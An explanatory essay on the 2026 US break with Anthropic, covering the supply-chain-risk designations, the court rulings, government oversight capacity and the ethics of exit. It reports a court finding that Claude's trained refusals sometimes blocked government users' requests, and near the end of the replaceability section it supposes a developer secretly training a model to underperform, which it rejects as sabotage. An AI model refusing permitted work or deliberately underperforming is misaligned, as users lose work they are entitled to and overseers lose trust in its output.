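# What happens to government oversight of AI when safety-focused developers leave defence and intelligence work

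## Background: the US break with Anthropic and what oversight capacity means

US armed forces and intelligence agencies buy advanced AI from private developers, some of which attach conditions to the sale. A safety-focused developer is one that keeps limits on the use of its models for stated safety reasons even when it loses business as a result. The label describes the company's policy and doesn't guarantee that its models are safe. When such a company's government work ends, the state has to find a replacement supplier. The question is whether the state then comes to depend on less cautious developers and becomes worse at judging and controlling AI, including the AI it uses itself. The opposing view is that a private company's limits were never a proper form of control, because decisions about war and surveillance belong to elected governments, legislatures and courts.

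The question became urgent in early 2026, when the US government broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude family of models.

### From supplier to supply chain risk

The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, first turned to Claude for help with military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the next two years, and most of the facts in it are undisputed. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's security agency gave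 Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

Throughout this period the Department was bound by contract limits, which are uses of a model that a buyer promises to avoid. Its limits were looser than those on commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software would identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack were met and launch the strike itself.

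In the autumn of 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft language from 4 December until 4 March. Amodei argued, partly on technical grounds, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

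On 9 January 2026, while those talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In a subsection promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Department contract for AI services. Such a term, previously demanded of one company, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits.

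Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Department wanted.

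The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Two days later the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

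Civilian agencies moved faster. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others cut off or refused access to Claude, although Anthropic's dispute had been with the Department alone. That dispute was not quite over on 4 March, the day after the determination, when Michael sent Amodei updated contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

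### Two designations and two courts

A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that lets a US agency bar a supplier's products from sensitive systems. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) noted that the label more typically goes to companies that officials suspect of ties to adversarial governments. Hegseth based his designation of Anthropic on two statutes. Congress requires challenges under the second to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits. It filed both on 9 March.

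| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision that Congress enacted after a 2010 committee report on attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, other manipulation |
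| Reach | The Department's national security systems | An agency's information technology, including work by subcontractors |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026; rehearing petition pending in late November |

In California, Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. She held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition, that the decision was arbitrary, and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to make defence contractors cut all commercial ties with the company. She also found a constitutional violation, concluding that the government had set out to make a public example of a critic. As evidence, she cited the government's conduct. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he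 called it a threat, and the Department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Anthropic lost on one substantial point, its claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. On 8 April it had already refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, then wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk, in part because trained refusals (a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests,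 whatever the contract says) had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Much turned on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority gave the word a neutral sense, to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and concluded that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on exactly this issue. For Henderson the statute covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract commits none. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary has Henderson arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.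 That is the reverse of the dissent, and probably the result of a dropped "not".)

The difference in wording between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains why the two courts ruled so differently on the same dispute, and if they had differed only on that point, both rulings could stand. The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while Katsas found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. They also disagreed about fair process. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March. Katsas nevertheless found that the Department had given prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, while Lin, in the section 3252 case, found that the company should have had a hearing before it was penalised.

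On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Morse based the forecast on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Meanwhile, the section 4713 designation stands, and the victory in California has not brought Claude back into the Department's systems. In early September, about a week after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers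 Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### Did Anthropic leave, or did the government throw it out?

A developer's exit from government work can happen by self-exclusion, when the developer withdraws or refuses the terms offered, or by exclusion, when the government bars it. The Anthropic case has elements of both, and each side emphasises the other's decision.

The government says Anthropic refused a contract term that every supplier had to accept, knowing the consequences. Katsas supported this account with a timeline, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet through 2024 and 2025 the Department took no action against it and gave it a share of a $200 million award. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons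 in democracies, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei had refused the clause for the last time, whereas a penalty for speech should have come sooner.

The Department also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Department objected to a supplier deciding which uses to allow. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in court. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s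 Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic says it was not trying to leave. It wanted to keep selling to the Department under two limits the Department had accepted from the start, and the Department changed the terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor if it wanted one. The Department could have accepted and let the relationship end through ordinary procurement channels, but, as the law blog Notice & Comment observed, it chose a rarely used security statute instead. Judge Lin likewise said that the Department was free to choose any AI vendor, but that the broad measures it took beyond that were illegal.

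The two accounts fit different parts of the loss. The end of new business with the Department comes closest to self-exclusion. Once the January memorandum was in force, a company that would not sign an "any lawful use" clause could not get a new contract, whatever Hegseth did next. The purge at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs was exclusion, as was the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military, because Anthropic had not refused to serve any of those customers. By the company's own evidence, that attempt put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars of contracts at risk. This matters for oversight because the government decides how far a ban reaches, so a developer that leaves to avoid doing harm controls only its own refusal.

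### What state oversight capacity is

State oversight capacity is a government's ability to know what AI systems do, judge their risks and act on that judgement. It covers both developers and the state's own agencies, and a government can be good at overseeing one but poor at overseeing the other. Overseeing developers might mean learning before a release that a model can find flaws in the software of a power grid, and getting the developer to deal with it. Overseeing agencies might mean discovering that an intelligence tool collects data on citizens whom the agency has no right to watch, and stopping it.

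Oversight capacity has several parts, and the Anthropic case illustrates each. Officials need access to the models, because without it they have only the developer's word. They also need to test the models. According to Judge Lin, cloud providers and the Department ran security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before anyone used it in operations. The evaluators gave each model prompts that mimicked real tasks and compared its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised this work. Once a model was in place, the company could not see what the Department asked it to do, so it had no direct way to detect misuse. Oversight of the Department's use therefore lay with the state from the beginning.

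Testing is of little use without expert staff who can interpret the results. The four-page memorandum in which Michael justified the section 3252 designation warned that Claude could "degrade" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable it in the middle of a war. According to evidence before Lin that the government did not rebut, a deployed model is static and Anthropic cannot access it. The government later retreated from the claim about backdoor access. This does not settle whether the Department was right to drop Claude, since the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, relying on Claude's restrictions. But it does suggest that the officials who wrote the assessment either lacked technical advice or did not use it.

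Oversight also requires legal authority to demand information, set conditions and halt a use. The two supply chain statutes provide a narrow piece of this authority. They let an agency exclude a product, but not inspect a model or require a developer to fix one. The last part of oversight capacity is alternative suppliers. An agency that finds a serious fault in its only AI system must either keep using the faulty system or stop the work, so its judgement of the fault has little effect. The Department gave itself six months to replace Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it during that time, even though the Department had just declared the product a threat to national security.

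Oversight capacity is different from having powerful AI. A military can run the strongest model on the market, on whatever terms it likes, with little idea how often the model is wrong, while a country with no advanced models of its own can employ excellent testers. The negotiations of early 2026 show this difference. Amodei's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare was about error rates, and a department with strong oversight capacity could have tested it and accepted or rejected it on the results. The public argument was mostly about who had the right to decide. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin wrote that the Department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Even if that is correct, the Department still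 needs a way to find out which functions are safe.

When a supplier leaves, the state certainly loses a capability. Whether it also loses oversight depends on which parts of its oversight capacity ended with the contract. A hard example is a laboratory that sells nothing to the military but gives government testers early access to every new model. The state's capacity to oversee that developer is almost intact, because its testers learn what the models can do before the public does. Its capacity to oversee its own military suffers more, because the armed forces will be running another company's model. Testing methods and a general sense of how such systems fail should carry over, but tests of one model cannot establish another model's error rate in a targeting system. The laboratory can also withdraw early access unless a law requires it.

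The nearest real case came less than six weeks after the ban. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. Lin took the account of the briefings from Anthropic's own declaration, but the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The case only partly matches the hard example, because the agencies were using Mythos as well as learning about it, and the National Security Agency is part of the Department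 that had barred the company. Still, officials learned early about a powerful model from a developer whose products the president had ordered them to abandon. Anthropic chose to tell them, and neither designation required it to.

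## The argument that exit leaves the state with less cautious suppliers

The Department still had to replace Claude, regardless of what officials learned about Mythos. The worry about exit is that if a less cautious developer takes over a cautious one's work, the armed forces will have much the same tool with fewer restraints, and the people who knew the old tool best will no longer work with the government. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

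1. The government goes on buying the capability after the exit.
2. The replacement supplier sets fewer limits than the departing supplier did.
3. The departing supplier's limits would have changed what the state did.
4. The departing supplier's staff, knowledge and cooperation helped the state to judge AI, and they leave with it.

Therefore exit lowers state oversight capacity.

The part of the argument that rests on premises 1 to 3 fails if any of them is false. A government that stops using the technology can't misuse it. A replacement supplier with equally strict limits restrains the government just as well, and losing limits that never changed anyone's conduct makes no difference. Premise 4 can hold even if premises 2 and 3 fail, because a supplier whose limits had no practical effect may still have taught officials a great deal.

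The chain also does not lead directly to the conclusion. A limit that a company writes into a contract restrains the state from outside, whereas oversight capacity belongs to the state itself. A limit contributes to that capacity when officials can use it to oversee conduct. For example, an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can check the agency's conduct against a written ban on domestic surveillance. A model's refusal can alert a commander to a request worth reconsidering. Losing a limit that does neither may worsen the state's conduct without weakening its oversight. Premise 4 avoids this problem because it directly concerns officials' knowledge.

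### Adverse selection and Akerlof's used cars

Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of a market drive out its better participants. The classic account is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after the American slang for bad cars. The owner of a used car knows how good it is, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

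Akerlof's example used abstract units of quality, but it is easily put in dollars. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at $10,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners who value their cars above that withdraw, and the average falls to $3,750 for owners and $5,625 for buyers, which is again too little. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do. If both sides could see the quality of each car, or if both were equally ignorant of it, cars would change hands at an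 average gain of $5,000, provided that buyers had the money.

Akerlof's model doesn't fit the Anthropic case well. In his used-car market, good cars disappear even though everyone wants them, because buyers can't see quality. The Department could see Anthropic's limits, having worked under them for about a year, and regarded them as a defect. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* traces the friction to agencies that wanted broader access than those limits allowed. The "any lawful use" term that followed was meant to select against suppliers with limits.

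Akerlof drew a similar distinction when he compared his market with Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. He called the analogy incomplete because people can presumably tell good money from bad.

Akerlof's market works better when someone trustworthy vouches for quality, such as a merchant who can recognise a good car and guarantee it. But if a department wants to avoid AI developers that enforce strict limits, a certificate identifying them would only help it do so. Better information for the buyer would therefore not change the outcome, though a legislature could change it by restricting what the department may buy or do.

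Some qualities of an AI supplier are hidden from the buyer. A department that has read the whole contract may still not know how often a model misidentifies vehicles, and it may learn that the model was trained to refuse a task only when a user requests it. If developers that insist on contractual limits also test their models more carefully, a buyer that rejects the limits could end up with less reliable models without realising it. This would be adverse selection in Akerlof's sense. The argument assumes that developers with strict contracts make more reliable models, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

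Legislators and the public are closer to Akerlof's buyer than the Department is. After OpenAI took Anthropic's place, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to uphold the same safety principles. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that it was "entirely unclear" how he could do so, given what Hegseth and Trump had said. People outside the government can't watch what happens on a classified network, so they have trouble telling a binding promise from an empty one. Akerlof argued that dishonest sellers not only cheat buyers but also drive honest sellers out of business. The AI case doesn't require dishonesty, because a developer has little to gain by losing a contract over an enforceable limit if a general promise of safety earns it as much public credit.

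### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) gives a different reason to worry about departures, one that holds even if the buyer is well informed. When an organisation is getting worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they were also the most likely to complain. Hirschman's examples included public schools and the Nigerian railways. When dissatisfied parents moved their children to private schools, the public schools lost their most demanding critics, and officials might even have welcomed the quiet. Exit did nothing to improve the service, and voice was "fatally weakened".

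Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, but a supplier such as Anthropic could also voice concerns. Amodei warned officials during the contract talks that Claude was unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Hegseth, other vendors had never raised such concerns. If he was right, the officials who work with those vendors will hear less about what the technology can't do.

Hirschman also observed that spokesmen for poorer regions such as southern Italy and north-eastern Brazil tended to regard emigration as a "hemorrhage" of their best talent. Premise 4 is a similar claim about expertise. When a developer leaves government work, officials lose the help its engineers would have given them, and a replacement may not have people who know the same things.

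The comparison is weaker when people leave loudly. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they came from, with émigrés, who continue to fight over it from abroad, and he thought that a spectacular enough exit came close to voice. Anthropic behaved more like an émigré. It lost its place in the contract talks, where a supplier can object to a clause before anyone signs it, but it explained its refusal in public, filed two lawsuits and went on briefing agencies about Mythos.

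Voice also depends on whether the other side has a reason to listen. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, modelled voice as a relational contract, an informal bargain that lasts because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. They showed that voice is more likely to emerge in markets with few firms, and tested the model on tweets to major US airlines. Hegseth's remark about the many other vendors suggests that the Department has little reason to listen to any one developer, even though only a few make the most advanced AI models. A department that can easily replace a supplier has little reason to heed its complaints. Easy replacement therefore strengthens premise 1, but it also means that the supplier gives up little influence by leaving.

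### "If I don't, someone else will"

The argument about exit resembles an old defence of morally doubtful work, that someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would be better off without such research but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover observed that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way.

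The excuse that someone else will do the work anyway would justify far too much, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer. Yet Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. A fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the qualified replacement ready to take the job, and the question then leads back to the same answer, that someone else will do the work.

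Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person or supplier refused. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, made it part of a method for comparing careers. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harm. An engineer who worries about the climate and joins an oil company does no additional damage if a replacement would have caused the same emissions, and might even find ways to reduce them. He gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

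Replaceability alone supports only the claim that refusing changes nothing. The claim that exit makes matters worse also requires the replacement to be less scrupulous. The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, devised a case with this structure, which MacAskill discusses. George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he declines, someone more zealous will take the job and push production further. Williams held that George still has a strong reason to decline because the work would violate his deepest commitments, an argument known as the objection from integrity.

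MacAskill accepted Williams's verdict on George but thought that few people are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against the work. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake, like a climate campaigner who refuses to work for oil companies even though a job at one would let her do more for the climate. Whether this reply applies to a developer depends on why the developer refuses the work. If it sets limits to reduce misuse, and leaving increases misuse, it should reconsider. If it refuses because it won't take part in certain acts, its objection doesn't depend on the consequences of leaving.

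Glover was less sympathetic to integrity. He discussed it as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover argued that someone who follows the principle when the total outcome is worse keeps their own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it. He thought the side effects of the decision were a better answer to the weapons scientist. By taking the job, a respected scientist makes the field more respectable among colleagues. By refusing on principle, the scientist may slightly improve the moral climate of the profession and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. These effects depend on who refuses. Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while an obscure scientist with a large family to support might have good reason to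 accept. A leading AI developer's position is much closer to Russell's than to the obscure scientist's.

An AI developer would find it difficult to copy Schindler's method of secretly doing the job badly. If it signed an "any lawful use" clause and then quietly trained its model to underperform, it would be committing something very like the sabotage that both supply chain statutes describe. Glover also objected that a scientist who works as slowly as possible without getting fired has to lie constantly, and that the habit is hard to confine to one part of life. The remaining option is to restrain the buyer's use openly, through contract limits and refusals that the buyer knows about, and the Department had just rejected that.

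Complicity is a separate objection. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of notes for an ethics course, sums up Glover's position: "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong." Eggleston's *Does Participation Matter?* (2009) discusses an alternative that even people who judge acts by their consequences might accept, which is that taking part in a harmful undertaking can matter morally even if the person's own contribution is redundant. In discussing arms sales, Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that most individuals who took part in death camps were replaceable, and that nobody thinks this made their actions permissible.

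A company may be right to refuse a contract on grounds of complicity or integrity even if the government ends up with a worse supplier, just as a doctor may be right to resign from a prison where the next doctor will be less humane. How the company's exit affects oversight is a separate question of fact. The answer depends on how likely the company is to be replaced and how much the limits it had imposed achieved.

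### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how those quantities combine. All the numbers are invented. Let *M* be the amount of misuse to expect from an AI system with no supplier limits. The departing supplier's limits prevent a share *a* of that misuse, the replacement supplier's limits prevent a share *b*, and *s* is the chance that the government finds a replacement. If the supplier stays, expected misuse is *M*(1 − *a*). If it leaves, expected misuse is *sM*(1 − *b*), because without a replacement there is no system to misuse. Exit is therefore worse when

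*s*(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

| Invented case | *s* | *a* | *b* | Misuse if the supplier stays | Misuse after exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest limits, replacement has none | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90*M* | 0.95*M* | +5% of *M* |
| Limits that prevented nothing | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.00*M* | 0.95*M* | −5% of *M* |
| Replacement's limits half as effective | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90*M* | 0.9025*M* | +0.25% of *M* |
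| Strong limits, replacement has none | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50*M* | 0.95*M* | +45% of *M* |
| Replacement harder to find | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90*M* | 0.70*M* | −20% of *M* |

If there is a 95% chance that a supplier with no limits will replace the departing one, exit does harm through this path only if the departing supplier's limits prevented more than 5% of misuse. Even a replacement with much weaker limits than the departing supplier's can remove most of that harm.

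The right value of *a* depends on how much the supplier could still have prevented by staying. Anthropic's only alternative to exit was to sign the "any lawful use" clause. A fair comparison would therefore set *a* at whatever trained refusals and private persuasion could have prevented after it signed, which may be much less than the original limits prevented. The Department's demand would have removed the rest of that protection even if Anthropic had stayed.

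The inequality also treats *s* as fixed, although one developer's exit may influence the others. Glover distinguished harms that build up gradually from those with an absolute threshold. An election has such a threshold, since a vote affects the result only if it is decisive. Replacement has one too, because the government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose three other developers could do the work, and each would independently agree with a probability of 63%. Then *s*, the chance that at least one agrees, is about 95%. If the first refusal encourages the others to refuse and lowers each probability to 50%, *s* falls to 87.5%. In the table's first case, misuse after exit would then be 0.875*M*, less than if the supplier had stayed. If the government's reprisals instead frighten the others and raise each probability to 80%, *s* rises to about 99%, and exit increases misuse by roughly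 9% of *M*.

Glover called such effects spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to follow, as in a run on a currency. He warned that it is hard to say where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. The signal to other suppliers could easily outweigh the direct effect of one company's exit, and nobody can tell from the exit alone which way the signal will influence them.

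The inequality leaves out premise 4. One way to add it is to suppose that the state's own overseers catch and stop some of the misuse that gets past the supplier's limits, say 30% with the departing supplier's help and 20% without it. If neither supplier's limits prevent anything, misuse is 0.70*M* if the supplier stays and 0.76*M* if it leaves (0.95 × 0.80). The loss of expertise can therefore make exit harmful even when the supplier's limits were useless.

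The calculation also leaves out points that favour the supplier's critics. It treats a failure to find a replacement as pure gain, but a military without the system also loses its legitimate uses, including some that might protect civilians. *M* also depends on an agreed definition of misuse. Someone who thinks only elected authorities should set the rules would say that a lawful use doesn't become misuse just because a supplier objects to it.

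### The argument in the 2026 dispute

Hegseth's remark about other vendors comes close to premise 1. He meant it to pressure Anthropic, but it also supports the worry about exit, because a department that has other vendors will carry on without the one that objects.

Schneier and Sanders, writing a week after the ban, agreed that the Department could carry on and called the split "probably the best outcome for Anthropic—and for the Pentagon". They argued that the leading models had become nearly interchangeable, since users preferred the best model from one provider to lower-ranked ones only about six times out of ten. The Department had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so it had alternatives even if every large technology company refused to sell to it. They thought a buyer of weapons could reasonably insist on products that meet its needs and a company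 could reasonably decline to supply them, and they objected only to the government's threats.

On this account, *s* is close to 1 whatever any one developer does, which strengthens premise 1. Writing on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders instead disputed the importance of premise 3. They admired Amodei's stand but considered it mostly posturing, and they didn't believe that one company's refusal could be a lasting barrier to military or surveillance uses of AI. They argued that if the public finds such uses unacceptable, it should pass new laws against them and strengthen the legal protections around procurement.

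Their commodity claim is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's praise for Claude's "exquisite capabilities", or with the reported interest in Mythos at agencies under orders to drop Anthropic. Their case for legislation is stronger, because a law binds every supplier and still applies if any of them leaves. But it doesn't rebut premise 4. To write and enforce a workable restriction on AI surveillance, a government needs officials who can find out what the systems do, and those officials learn some of what they know from the developers.

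## Whether other suppliers fill the gap

Premise 1 is that the government keeps buying the capability after a supplier leaves. The Pentagon's migration away from Claude is a hard test of this premise because the Department had no second supplier on its classified networks at the time of the break.

### Dependence on Claude before the break

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Department's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. On 19 February 2026 Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the defence software company Palantir. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on unclassified systems. Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon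 Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, described Claude Gov as a favoured option among defence personnel because it was easy to use.

Claude's most sensitive known use was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps the military analyse intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes. US forces relied on it in their operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised large amounts of information, and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. Losing it would have slowed analysts down but would not have disabled any weapons.

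A source close to Palantir told the magazine that installing a different model was simple, but that the switch was slow because engineers had to detach Claude from each tool separately, security officials had to approve the replacement, and users had to learn how the new model behaved. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months.

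### The migration and its moving deadline

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, but replacing Claude in practice took longer. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The armed forces therefore went on using Claude in a war for weeks after Hegseth had declared it a security risk.

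Other organisations dropped Claude faster. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel, Arlon Smith, told Janes, the defence publisher, that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Ten start-ups backed by one investment firm, J2 Ventures, had already stopped using it for defence work and were looking for substitutes, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

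The deadline for everyone else slipped twice, as Breaking Defense (2026) worked out from two internal memoranda. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. The March removal order from Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, gave components 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical order that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The new order omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had provisionally blocked one of the two designations a week earlier, which probably explains the omission and may explain the restart. The extra four weeks are therefore only weak evidence that the Department was struggling to replace Claude.

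The exemption in the March order is a better sign of expected difficulty. Units could apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for "mission-critical activities" if they had no viable alternative and submitted a plan for managing the risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Officials evidently thought six months might not be enough for every unit.

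Meanwhile, the list of suppliers grew. On 1 May the Department signed agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The seven included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, found that generals and investors were suddenly calling much smaller defence AI start-ups, such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, a company of 19 people in California. Second Front, which helps technology firms qualify for secure Pentagon networks, reported a "massive increase" in demand. These calls show that the Department wanted more suppliers, but not that a firm of 19 could take over Claude's work. The companies that replaced Claude in Maven were among the largest in the industry.

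By August, officials claimed that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the classified version of Claude now ran other models, and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 10 September, Michael gave reporters a lower figure. "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," he said, adding that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

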